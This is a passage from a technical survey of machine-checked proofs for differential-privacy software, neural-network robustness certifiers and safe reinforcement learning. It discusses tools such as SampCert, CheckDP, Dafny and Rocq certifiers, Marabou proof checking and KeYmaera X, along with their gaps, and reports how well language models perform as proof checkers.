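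The owner of the program can make testing easier by publishing the exact probabilities of its outputs. Even if the tester doesn't trust this description, it reduces the number of runs needed for a positive delta from almost proportional to the number of possible outputs to proportional to its square root. Cebere and colleagues avoid much of the problem with a record-and-replay test that directly compares the inputs to each noise step inside the program. Tests of robustness verifiers have a similar weakness, because a false proof can go unnoticed if nobody finds a counterexample.

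### AI models as proof checkers

Language models can look for errors in proofs. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAI's GPT-5 to check 2,500 papers from three leading machine learning venues. The model first listed objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and invalid proof steps, then reviewed its list and removed suspected false alarms. It flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper, 54% of them in the mathematics.

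The researchers then checked all 316 flags in 60 of the papers themselves. They confirmed 263 and rejected 53, so about one flag in six was a false alarm. They rated 86 of the confirmed mistakes as potentially serious, meaning the mistake could change a result, alter its interpretation or confuse a typical reader. The researchers were judging their own tool. They also picked the 60 papers from those with at least one flag for a potentially serious mistake, so these figures may not apply to all the papers.

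One of the flagged proofs was in a 2021 paper on neural networks that process graphs. According to its theorem, the network never gives two different graphs the same representation if none of its components gives two different inputs the same output. The proof assumes that two graphs with the same final representation have the same end nodes, with the same values at each. But the last component receives the values as an unordered collection, so equal representations show only that the collections match, not that the same nodes have the same values.

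To measure how many mistakes the checker misses, Bianchi and colleagues planted 90 errors in copies of five papers they had co-written. The checker found 60% of them, and 67% of the mathematical ones.

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) reports a similar miss rate for mathematics papers with errors their authors later corrected. Two AI verifiers each missed about 40% of the known errors, even after eight attempts per paper. They also flagged several other passages per paper. Some of those may be real but unrecorded errors, but a mathematician has to work through each one to find out, whereas a short calculation can confirm a counterexample like the one for Adam.

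## What machine-checked proofs cover in differential privacy

A proof assistant such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle checks a proof that someone has written in a formal language, and accepts it only if every step follows by fixed rules from the stated definitions and axioms. The invalid multiplication in the faulty sparse vector proof could not have passed this check. Language models read proofs much as human reviewers do, and they miss many of the errors.

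A machine-checked proof covers only the statement that someone wrote down. A typical theorem states that if a query returns a whole number and has sensitivity at most $\Delta$, adding Laplace noise of scale $\Delta/\varepsilon$ makes the result $\varepsilon$-differentially private, where neighboring datasets are lists that differ by one row. A hospital that stores one row per visit can apply this theorem and still give frequent patients too little protection. Its program may also calculate $\Delta$ incorrectly or differ from the function in the theorem. The proof assistant cannot detect any of these problems, because the hospital's data and code are not part of the statement.

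### Proofs that pair two runs

The usual way to prove a program private is to add up the privacy losses of its steps. For the sparse vector technique, this gives a bound that grows with the number of questions, even though the real loss does not. In *Proving Differential Privacy via Probabilistic Couplings*, Barthe, Gaboardi and colleagues (2016) gave the first machine-checked proof of the technique's core, a program that reports the first question whose noisy answer reaches a noisy threshold. They had long believed such proofs were beyond their methods.

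Their proof pairs each run on one dataset with a run on the neighboring dataset that has the same output. Probability theorists call such a pairing a coupling. Suppose a value is $v_1$ on the first dataset and $v_2$ on the second, and Laplace noise of scale $1/\varepsilon$ turns these into $x_1$ and $x_2$. For any whole number $k$, one may pair the runs so that

$$x_2 = x_1 + k \qquad \text{at a privacy cost of} \qquad |k + v_1 - v_2| \, \varepsilon.$$

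If $k = 0$, the noisy values are equal, and the privacy loss is that of ordinary Laplace noise. If $k = v_2 - v_1$, both runs use the same noise, and there is no privacy loss.

Now consider one noisy comparison. The threshold is 4, and the true count is 5 on the first dataset and 4 on the second. The program adds noise of scale $2/\varepsilon$ to the threshold and $4/\varepsilon$ to the count. The proof first pairs the runs so that the noisy threshold is 1 higher in the second run, which costs $\varepsilon/2$. What happens next depends on the output:

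- If the first run gives "above", the noisy count in the second run must also be 1 higher. The cost is $|1 + 5 - 4| \cdot \varepsilon/4 = \varepsilon/2$, which brings the total to $\varepsilon$.
- If the first run gives "below", both runs can use the same noise for the count. The true count is at most 1 higher on the second dataset and the threshold is exactly 1 higher, so the second run also gives "below", at no further cost.

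The program can therefore compare any number of counts, and its privacy loss comes only from the threshold and the one "above" answer. Because different outputs need different pairings, Barthe and colleagues also proved that finding a pairing for each output separately is enough. They checked the proofs in an experimental version of the proof assistant EasyCrypt. *Probabilistic Couplings for Probabilistic Reasoning* (2017) extends the method to a version of the program that keeps the same noisy threshold for several "above" answers.

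The same reasoning shows why the variant in Roth's lecture notes is faulty. It releases the noisy count itself, so that count would have to be equal in both runs. But the threshold is 1 higher in the second run, so a count that only just reached it in the first run would fall short. Leaving the threshold unchanged does not help, because every "below" answer then adds to the privacy loss. Releasing the gap between the noisy count and the noisy threshold instead fixes the problem, because both numbers rise by 1 in the second run and the gap stays the same.

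### Checkers that search for the proof

Writing such proofs by hand takes expertise, so researchers have automated much of the work. *LightDP* (Zhang and Kifer, 2016) introduced a small programming language in which each variable's type records how far its values differ between the paired runs. The type checker confirms that both runs give the same output. It then produces a program without randomness, in which an extra variable adds up the privacy loss. A standard program verifier can show that this variable never exceeds epsilon. For the sparse vector technique, the programmer needs to write only two lines of annotation.

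LightDP can also search for the pairing that gives the smallest privacy bound. Raising the threshold by 2 and the noise on an "above" answer by 3 would give a valid proof, but of a weaker bound, $1.75\varepsilon$. The search finds the shifts of 1 and 2, which give $\varepsilon$.

If LightDP fails to find a proof, the programmer does not learn whether the program is faulty. *CheckDP* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2020) looks for a proof and a counterexample together. It starts with a template for the pairing with unknown numbers, all set to zero. It searches for an input on which this pairing fails, then for new numbers that work on every input found so far, and repeats. If no numbers work, it looks for a single input that no pairing in the template can handle. A separate verifier checks each proof, and a program that calculates exact probabilities checks each counterexample.

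CheckDP proved nine correct algorithms, each within 70 seconds, and refuted nine faulty ones, each within 15. It took 5.7 seconds to refute the variant that releases the noisy count. In the counterexample, the threshold is 0 and the five true answers are all 0 on one dataset and 1, 1, 1, 1 and −1 on the other. The output that exposes the privacy violation is four "below" answers followed by the number 1. StatDP, which tests programs by running them many times, found no counterexample for two of the nine faulty algorithms. One of those two has the same error as the noisy-count variant, in a newer version of the technique.

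Both tools take the sensitivity of each query as given, so they cannot detect errors in calculating it. They cover only guarantees with a delta of zero, which excludes DP-SGD because it uses Gaussian noise. They analyze short algorithms written in their own languages, and Wang and colleagues exclude larger iterative programs such as k-means clustering.

### SampCert and its verified noise

A proof by coupling assumes that the program can draw perfect Laplace noise. SampCert, a project by researchers at Amazon and New York University, also proves this part. *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy* reports that SampCert has more than 12,000 lines of proof in Lean, covering the definitions of privacy, the rules for combining private steps and the programs that draw the noise.

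To avoid rounding, SampCert draws whole numbers and calculates only with whole numbers and fractions. For Laplace noise of scale $t$, one of its programs repeats a trial that succeeds with probability $e^{-1/t}$ until the first failure and uses the number of successes as the size of the noise. A coin flip sets the sign. If the result is "minus zero", the program starts again.

That last step is easy to forget, and leaving it out would make zero twice as likely as it should be relative to every other number. With a scale of 2, intended for an epsilon of 0.5, zero would be 3.3 times as likely as 1, although the guarantee allows a factor of only 1.65. The real epsilon would be about 1.19. Lean would reject a proof that this program draws Laplace noise, because the proof has to show that the program returns every whole number with the probability given by the formula. SampCert's proofs take one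 number at a time, showing that the probability of returning it is correct after a certain number of rounds of the loop and that further rounds do not change it.

The proof for discrete Gaussian noise needs Fourier analysis, which the SampCert team could take from Lean's mathematics library. An older tool, CertiPriv, had a rule for such noise in Rocq, but users had to prove a difficult bound before applying it, and CertiPriv contains no completed example.

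SampCert also contains a proof of the sparse vector technique from Dwork and Roth's textbook. The team rewrote the program through a chain of nine equivalent versions until it matched the textbook's argument. SampCert defines privacy only for programs that stop with probability 1, but this program might never stop if the questions never end. The team therefore had to add a condition on the questions that the textbook does not discuss, for example that their answers have a common lower bound, to ensure that the program stops with probability 1.

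Amazon Web Services uses the verified noise programs in its differential privacy products. It has not deployed SampCert's verified queries, such as histograms, because its existing queries are part of a highly optimized database and would be harder to replace. The verified programs do not seem to be slower than unverified ones. The Gaussian sampler ran more than twice as fast as the code Canonne and colleagues published for the same method. The team also proved two Laplace samplers equivalent, so the program can safely switch to whichever is faster.

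### Continuous noise and floating point

In *Formalization of Differential Privacy in Isabelle/HOL* (2024), Sato and Minamide formalized the continuous version of the theory, which most pen-and-paper proofs use. They believe theirs is the first such formalization in a proof assistant. It includes the Laplace mechanism and "report noisy max", which picks the highest of several noisy counts. They proved that report noisy max is $\varepsilon$-differentially private for any number of counts $m$, whereas adding up the losses for each count gives a bound of $m\varepsilon$. *Formalization of Rényi Differential Privacy in Isabelle/HOL* (2026) covers a variant of differential privacy that many privacy accountants use.

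Sato and Minamide's theorems are about real numbers, and their work includes no runnable program. The theorems are still useful for software, because a proof about rounded noise may compare it with ideal noise, as Mironov's proof for the snapping mechanism does. Without a separate proof making that comparison, the theorems do not apply to a floating-point program.

Susag and Hsu's tool, FPLinko, instead analyzes C++ code after a compiler has translated it into an intermediate format. It follows every path through the code and computes the exact probability of each possible floating-point output. It found counterexamples to the privacy of textbook Laplace noise, although the same algorithm can be proved private when its numbers are treated as real numbers. So far the tool has handled only half precision, which has 11 significant binary digits.

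The table compares what these methods take for granted.

| Method | Arithmetic | Randomness | Link to a running program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barthe and colleagues | Exact whole numbers | Perfect Laplace noise | None |
| LightDP, CheckDP | Exact | Perfect Laplace noise | Someone must translate the algorithm by hand |
| Sato and Minamide | Real numbers | Perfect continuous noise | None |
| SampCert | Exact whole numbers and fractions | Perfectly random bytes from the operating system | 57 lines of unverified C++, or a translation to Python |
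| Susag and Hsu | Half-precision floating point | Perfectly random whole numbers | The last stage of the compiler |

None of these proofs covers running time. This matters for SampCert because its samplers follow those of Canonne and colleagues, whose released code revealed the size of the noise through its running time. The SampCert team lists as future work a proof that its samplers have no such leaks.

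### Which privacy failures the proofs would have stopped

A method would have stopped a failure if nobody could have completed the required proof for the faulty algorithm or program.

| Failure | Stopped by | Missed by |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty sparse vector variants | Coupling proofs, LightDP, CheckDP, SampCert | – |
| Wrong sensitivity in a library function | SampCert, if the function itself is written in Lean | LightDP, CheckDP, verified noise alone |
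| Gaps in Laplace noise | SampCert, FPLinko | Coupling proofs, LightDP, CheckDP, the Isabelle work |
| Timing of the noise | None | All |
| Shuffled batches in DP-SGD | A proof that includes how the program picks batches | A proof that assumes Poisson sampling |

Several bugs in Python libraries would have been hard to write in SampCert. Its noise function accepts only positive whole numbers as settings, so a programmer could not have set the scale to zero, as Synthcity's code allows. Its rule for post-processing applies only to functions that do not receive the dataset, so a programmer whose code reads a column's range or a list of diagnoses from the private data would have to prove separately that this step is private. MOSTLY AI's engine spends $\varepsilon$ twice on some columns, and SampCert's rule for combining steps would give a total of $2\varepsilon$.

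SampCert would also have prevented the error in the classical formula for Gaussian noise, which is wrong at large epsilon. It first proves a bound $\rho = \Delta^2/(2\sigma^2)$ on a different measure of privacy loss, then converts it with

$$\varepsilon = \rho + \sqrt{4\rho \ln(1/\delta)}.$$

For an epsilon of 16 and a delta of $10^{-5}$, the classical formula gives a $\sigma$ of about $0.30\Delta$. At that noise level, $\rho$ is 5.45 and the conversion gives an epsilon of 21.3. This is a valid upper bound on the exact value of about 18.9, while the claimed 16 is too low.

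All of this requires that someone write the whole calculation in Lean. A verified noise program inside an unverified library would still have drawn noise of the wrong size, though with the correct distribution. A proof of the original JAM algorithm would not have helped with Private-PGM's faulty version, because the original code was already correct. Lean's whole numbers also have no upper limit, so a correct proof about a sum in Lean does not apply to a database that adds 64-bit numbers, where the sum can overflow.

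With zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique, the owner of a dataset can show, without revealing the data, that a computation followed a stated algorithm. As Cebere and colleagues point out, these proofs do not show that the algorithm itself is private.

### Cost and adoption

Cebere and colleagues consider formal verification too restrictive for most existing software. Developers usually have to rewrite an entire pipeline in a specialized language that few of them know and that is hard to connect to established Python or C++ code. The researchers report that these languages offer strong guarantees but have seen little practical use.

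A company can avoid most of this work by verifying one small component with a simple interface, as Amazon did. Once the basic theory is in place, further proofs can also be short. For example, SampCert's privacy proof for histograms takes fewer than 50 lines.

How much a verified noise sampler helps depends on where the errors are. Cebere and colleagues argue that most violations come from mistakes in the code around the noise, such as wrong sensitivities and budgets, and their audit of 12 libraries supports this. A verified sampler would have prevented few of the bugs they found. It does prevent rounding errors in the noise, but the audit did not cover those.

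OpenDP takes a less laborious approach to the surrounding code. People write and review proofs for the library's components by hand, and no program checks the proofs or confirms that the code matches them. The library tracks sensitivity and privacy loss when users combine components, so programmers can build private analyses without learning a proof assistant. Moving an existing pipeline to OpenDP can still require a substantial rewrite. OpenDP had rounding errors before version 0.5, though the 2026 audit found no violations in the parts it covered.

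A team that cannot rewrite its pipeline could use a verified noise sampler and check the code that the sampler's proof doesn't cover with the record-and-replay test.

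## What machine-checked proofs cover in robustness and reinforcement learning

A Lipschitz-based certifier is easier to verify than most machine learning software because it is a short program that multiplies a few norms and compares scores. The effort of verifying it depends on the length of its code, not the size of the network. Tobler and colleagues verified such a certifier in 2025, but a year later Murray, a member of the same team, showed that it could still issue false certificates.

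### The certifier verified in Dafny

Dafny is a programming language in which the programmer writes, next to the code, what each function requires and must achieve. Dafny then tries to prove that the code meets these conditions.

In Tobler and colleagues' program, the function that checks a prediction takes the network's scores, a radius and a table of Lipschitz constants. If it returns "certified", every input within the radius must get the same class. This must hold for every network for which the constants are valid and every input that produces those scores. The function that computes a matrix's norm must return a value at least as large as the true norm.

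These conditions rule out the faults in GloRo. Code that ignores tied classes cannot meet the first condition. The verified code compares the winner with every other class and rejects the prediction unless the winner's lead is larger than the constant times the radius. If two classes tie, the lead is zero, so the code rejects the prediction even at a radius of zero. Power iteration cannot meet the second condition because it approaches the norm from below, so Tobler and colleagues used Gram iteration.

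The program also avoids rounding errors in its own calculations, because Dafny turns real numbers into exact fractions. Repeated multiplication would make these fractions very long, so the program cuts each matrix entry to 16 decimal places after every step and adds a bound on the resulting error to the norm.

Square roots need a different method because most of them are not fractions. The program uses Heron's method, which starts with a number $r$ at least as large as $\sqrt x$ and repeatedly replaces it with the average of $r$ and $x/r$. For $\sqrt 2$, this gives 2, 1.5, 1.4167 and 1.4142157, while the true value is about 1.4142136. The average never falls below the true root, so the program has a valid upper bound whenever it stops. In an earlier example, a computer stored $\sqrt 2$ as 1.41 and certified a radius that was slightly too large. With 1.4167, it would have certified a radius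 of 0.706, just below the correct 0.707.

Verification hardly weakened the results. At a radius of 0.3, the program certified 95.74% of the MNIST test images, compared with 95.76% for GloRo. Known attacks changed the prediction for about 2.5% of the images, so no sound certifier could have certified more than about 97.5%. The main drawback was the time needed to compute the constants, which was 17 minutes for the MNIST network and 19 hours for the CIFAR-10 network. Each prediction then took only about 8 milliseconds to check.

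Tobler and colleagues entered some standard mathematical facts as axioms instead of proving them, such as the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and the fact that a matrix's norm is at most its Frobenius norm. A bigger gap is that the program defines a neural network using real numbers, while deployed networks use floating point. Tobler and colleagues pointed this out and left it to future work.

### False certificates from verified code

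Lipschitz constants usually overestimate how much a network's scores can change. The overestimate might have been large enough to offset the deployed network's rounding errors, so Murray searched for counterexamples in three ways.

The first search was for any false certificate. It started from a test image, moved to the boundary between two classes and looked for a pair of nearby points on opposite sides of it. A pair counted if the certifier certified the first point at a radius that included the second. Murray stopped after finding 30 such pairs for each of the three networks. The radii were between about $4 \times 10^{-8}$ and $2 \times 10^{-6}$, far too small to matter in practice. They varied with the number format, ranging from about 0.0004 to 0.009 with 16-bit numbers and staying below $10^{-14}$ with double precision.

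The second search used ordinary test images and the standard radii (0.3 for MNIST, 0.25 for Fashion MNIST and 0.141 for CIFAR-10). It covered only altered images with normal whole-number pixel values, and found no false certificates. The search could have missed some, but the rounding errors in these networks are tiny compared with the slack in most certificates.

For the third search, Murray assumed that an attacker had chosen the weights. The altered networks add a large constant to every neuron in the last hidden layer and then subtract its effect from the final scores. In exact arithmetic, the two changes almost cancel. But 32-bit floating-point numbers near one million are 0.0625 apart, so adding a million to 0.7 and then subtracting it gives 0.6875. The alteration made the rounding errors in the MNIST network's scores about a million times larger, yet its accuracy fell only from 98.40%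 to 98.33%.

| Altered network | Radius | Certificates refuted | Share of all certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 24 | 0.25% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 204 | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 370 | 7.9% |

These counts are minimums because the search was incomplete. Murray confirmed every pair of images in exact arithmetic.

None of this contradicts the Dafny proof, which is about networks that calculate with real numbers. The proof does not cover the altered networks even in exact arithmetic, because it defines networks without biases (constants that a layer adds to its results). The same reasoning still works with biases, since adding the same constant to two outputs does not change the distance between them.

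### The repair in Rocq

Murray's new certifier keeps the exact network's Lipschitz constant and subtracts an allowance for rounding, which has two parts because the program knows only the rounded scores. The proof first goes from the rounded lead at the input $x$ to the exact lead at $x$, then to the exact lead at a nearby input $x'$, and finally to the rounded lead at $x'$. The certificate is valid if

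$$\text{margin}(x) - E_x - L \cdot r - E_{\text{ball}} > 0,$$

where $E_x$ limits the rounding error in the lead at $x$ and $E_{\text{ball}}$ limits it at every input within the radius $r$.

The program calculates both parts layer by layer. If $d_k$ is the largest possible error after layer $k$, then

$$d_k = \alpha_k d_{k-1} + \beta_k,$$

where $\alpha_k$ is roughly the norm of the layer's weight matrix and $\beta_k$ is the new rounding error that the layer adds. The program uses this formula for a layer only after checking that no number there can overflow.

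The new certifier rejected every false certificate from Murray's searches. For the altered networks, it certified nothing at all at the standard radii.

For ordinary networks, the drop in certified images depends on the task. In the basic version, the share of images certified fell only from 95.74% to 95.50% on MNIST, but from 46.12% to 18.90% on CIFAR-10. Measuring the network's behavior in double precision before deployment raised the CIFAR-10 figure to 32.95%. A network for handwritten characters with the same hidden layers lost only 1.2 percentage points, so network size does not explain the CIFAR-10 loss. Rounding errors grow with the input, and CIFAR-10 inputs are about 207 times as large as the certified radius, compared with 35 times for the characters. The errors therefore offset more of the winning class's lead on CIFAR-10.

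Murray also sped up Gram iteration by running it in double precision and adding a bound on the rounding error. Computing the norms for CIFAR-10 then took 19.5 seconds, and the results matched the exact calculation to about ten digits.

Rocq checked the theory behind all of this, but the proof makes ten assumptions about matrix norms: that a suitable norm exists, and nine textbook properties such as the triangle inequality. The results came from a separate Python program of about 2,000 lines, which remains unverified. Its exact-arithmetic part gives the same results as the Dafny certifier on the three image networks. For the parts that deal with rounding in the network, users have to rely on Murray's audit of the code.

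Murray used the AI tools Claude Code and ChatGPT to develop the proofs and the Python program. Rocq catches any invalid step in the proofs, so a person needs to check only the definitions, assumptions and theorem statements. The program has no comparable safeguard.

| | Dafny certifier | Murray's certifier |
|---|---|---|
| Network in the theorem | Real numbers, no biases | Floating point, with biases |
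| Checked by machine | The program itself | The theory, including rounding |
| Main gap | Rounding in the deployed network | The Python program |
| CIFAR-10 images certified | 46.12% | 32.95% |

To avoid both gaps, a certifier would need a verified program that implements the floating-point theory. Murray suggests generating one from the Rocq development but has not yet done so.

### Verifiers that output proofs

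General-purpose verifiers are too large to verify in the same way, but a smaller program can check their answers. Unlike a counterexample, a claim that a property holds is hard to check, so in 2022 Isac and colleagues extended the verifier Marabou to output a proof with each such claim.

Marabou divides a problem into cases, according to whether individual ReLU neurons output their input or zero. Within each case, the network's calculations are linear. The proof gives each constraint in the case a weight, so that the weighted constraints add up to a contradiction. Suppose a violation of the property would require $x + y \le 1$, $x \ge 0.8$ and $y \ge 0.5$. Adding the last two gives $x + y \ge 1.3$, which contradicts the first, so no violation is possible in this case. Finding the right weights can take a long search, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition.

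Desmartin and colleagues later wrote a checker for these proofs in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover, and proved that the checker is correct. It uses exact arithmetic, so rounding cannot make it accept an invalid proof. If a bug in Marabou leads to a false claim, the checker rejects the proof.

Checking Marabou's proofs would catch false results like those it returned in 2023, but only for networks that the proof format supports. Isac and colleagues designed the format for piecewise-linear operations such as ReLU, while the 2023 results were about vision transformers, which also use other operations. The checker also does not verify that Marabou translated the user's network into the right constraints. A valid proof applies to the network in exact arithmetic, so the certificate may still be false for the deployed program.

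The solvers that Yang and colleagues built for binarized networks, which avoid the rounding problem, also output proofs for a separate checker.

### Automatic proofs for a certifier's rules

Instead of checking each answer, a developer can prove once that the verifier's mathematical rules are sound. Many verifiers calculate bounds for every neuron and have a separate rule for each operation. For example, suppose the input $x$ of a ReLU neuron is between $l$ and $u$, with $l$ negative and $u$ positive. A common rule bounds the output by

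$$\max(0, x) \le \frac{u\,(x - l)}{u - l}.$$

With $l = -1$ and $u = 3$, the bound is $0.75(x + 1)$, which holds over the whole range. If a developer writes $x + l$ by mistake, the bound becomes $0.75(x - 1)$. This fails at $x = 0$, where the output is 0 but the bound is −0.75.

*Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) presents ProveSound, a tool that finds such mistakes or proves there are none. The developer writes the rules in a small language called ConstraintFlow. ProveSound then uses Z3, a program that solves logical and arithmetic constraints, to check whether any values could make the new bounds false.

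The rules have to work for every network, but ProveSound creates symbols only for the neurons that a rule uses. It assumes only that those neurons' existing bounds are correct. A proof therefore covers networks with any number of layers, as long as no layer is wider than a chosen limit. Singh and colleagues used this method to prove the rules of several well-known verifiers. For DeepPoly, proving the ReLU rule took about 1.5 seconds, and proving the rule for fully connected layers took about 15 minutes with a limit of 2,048 neurons per layer.

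Machine-checked proofs are particularly useful when developers change a verifier to make it faster, because the published proof may not apply to the new version. Singh and colleagues proved the rules correct for two modified versions of DeepPoly. One traces bounds back through only two layers, and the other reuses bounds from earlier calculations.

ProveSound also rejected faulty rules, but Singh and colleagues had created the faults by inserting random errors, so the experiments do not show how many real mistakes the tool would find. The tool also leaves out the rules for some smooth functions, such as sigmoid and tanh, because there may be no method that can always decide whether those rules are sound.

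The proofs cover the rules as written in ConstraintFlow, not the program that people run. Singh and colleagues consider Dafny unsuitable for the usual verification libraries, such as auto_LiRPA, because these are large and use complicated programming techniques. ProveSound can prove a rule for taking an average, but the rule takes the pixels in each window as given. ProveSound would therefore probably have missed auto_LiRPA's average pooling bug, which concerned how the window moves. Its proofs also assume exact arithmetic.

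### Verified limits on a learning controller

In reinforcement learning, a proof can restrict what the agent may do while it learns. In 2018, Fulton and Platzer introduced one such method, Justified Speculative Control, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* and tested it on a simulated car that follows another car.

An engineer first writes a model of the two cars, with equations for their motion and a list of actions the following car may take in each situation. The car may close in faster only if it could still avoid a collision after the next decision. Suppose it decides once per second and can change its speed by 2 meters per second each time. If the cars are 5 meters apart and moving at the same speed, speeding up for one second shrinks the gap to 4 meters. The car then needs 1 more meter to match the leader's speed again, so the model allows it to speed up. If the cars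 started 1.5 meters apart, only 0.5 meters would remain, so the model forbids speeding up.

KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software with physical motion, checks the proof that the cars in this model never collide. It also produces two tests that run while the car is driving. One checks whether the model allows an action, and the other checks whether the last movement matched the model's equations. As long as the movements match the equations, the agent may choose only among the allowed actions. When they don't, the proof no longer applies, and the agent may take any action.

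Fulton and Platzer proved that if the model is accurate, the agent never reaches an unsafe state, even during training. They compared their method with ordinary Q-learning, which estimates the long-term reward of each action from experience. The table shows the results from 12,848 starting situations after 100,000 training steps. In the last two columns, the simulation had a 5% chance of moving the cars 2 units closer together without warning.

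| Outcome | Verified limits | Ordinary | Verified limits, disturbed | Ordinary, disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashed | 0 | 10,492 | 5 | 10,561 |
| Fell too far behind | 12,375 | 2,284 | 12,359 | 2,242 |
| Followed steadily | 473 | 72 | 484 | 45 |

The car with verified limits never crashed when the model was accurate, as the theorem guarantees. But it lost the leading car in 96% of the cases, because the theorem does not require the car to keep up.

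The five crashes with disturbances do not refute the theorem, because the cars no longer moved as the model assumed. The program can detect a mismatch only after it has happened, which may be too late. With the strongest disturbances in a further test, crashes rose to 41. Rewarding the agent for returning to situations that fit the model reduced them to 34.

*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) replaced the single model with a set of candidates, each with its own proof. The agent may take only actions that are safe under all of them, and it discards a candidate when the observed movements contradict it. The guarantee holds if at least one of the original candidates is accurate. In a test where the car's response to acceleration commands varied by an unknown factor, the new method had no crashes, while the 2018 method had 204 over 1,000 training episodes.

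This weaker condition can still fail, because an engineer may not have thought of the right model. The software also had an unverified step, because Fulton and Platzer translated the runtime tests into Python by hand. They note that a verified way to generate the program exists.

### Formal proofs of learning theory

Other researchers have formalized the theory of reinforcement learning. In CertRL, Vajjha and colleagues used Rocq (then called Coq) to prove that two textbook methods for finding the best policy converge for problems with finitely many states and known transition probabilities. In 2025, Shangtong Zhang proved in Lean that Q-learning converges with probability 1 under suitable conditions. Outside reinforcement learning, Sonoda and colleagues formalized, also in Lean, a standard bound on how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data.

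These proofs provide definitions and results that later work can reuse, but they do not make a policy safe. Q-learning can converge to a dangerous policy if the reward does not penalize danger. Like Sato and Minamide's work on privacy, the proofs also concern idealized mathematics rather than the programs engineers run.

### The barrier theorem and Soft-SPIBB

A proof assistant would have rejected the proof of the false theorem about stochastic barrier functions. Clark's induction over crossing times works only if those times go to infinity, and the proof assistant would have required that step to be proved. Nobody could have proved it, because an example by So and colleagues shows that the times don't always go to infinity.

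Getting stuck there would not have shown that the theorem was false. The same argument also failed for reciprocal barrier functions, but So and colleagues found a different proof for those. Someone might also have entered the missing claim as an axiom, and the proof assistant would then have accepted the false theorem. A reader can guard against this by checking which axioms a proof uses.

Soft-SPIBB is a different case because its theorem is correct. Someone could state Assumption 1 as a condition in Lean, prove the theorem and still describe the algorithm as "provably safe", even though Lean does not check whether the condition holds for any realistic problem.

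Finding a single example that satisfies the assumption would not have revealed the fault either. In a problem with one state and one action that always leads back to it, the uncertainty at the next step equals the current uncertainty, so the assumption holds with $\kappa = 1$. The fault appears only when someone tries to prove the assumption for a problem in which the data divide among several next states.

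A formal proof might have exposed the original argument's questionable use of Hoeffding's inequality, because Lean would have required a proof that the averaged quantities are independent.

Fulton and Platzer's program tests its main assumption while it runs by comparing the car's movements with the model. A program using Soft-SPIBB cannot check Assumption 1 directly, because the assumption depends on the true transition probabilities, which are unknown in real applications. Researchers can check it in simulated problems, where they know those probabilities, as Scholl and colleagues did.
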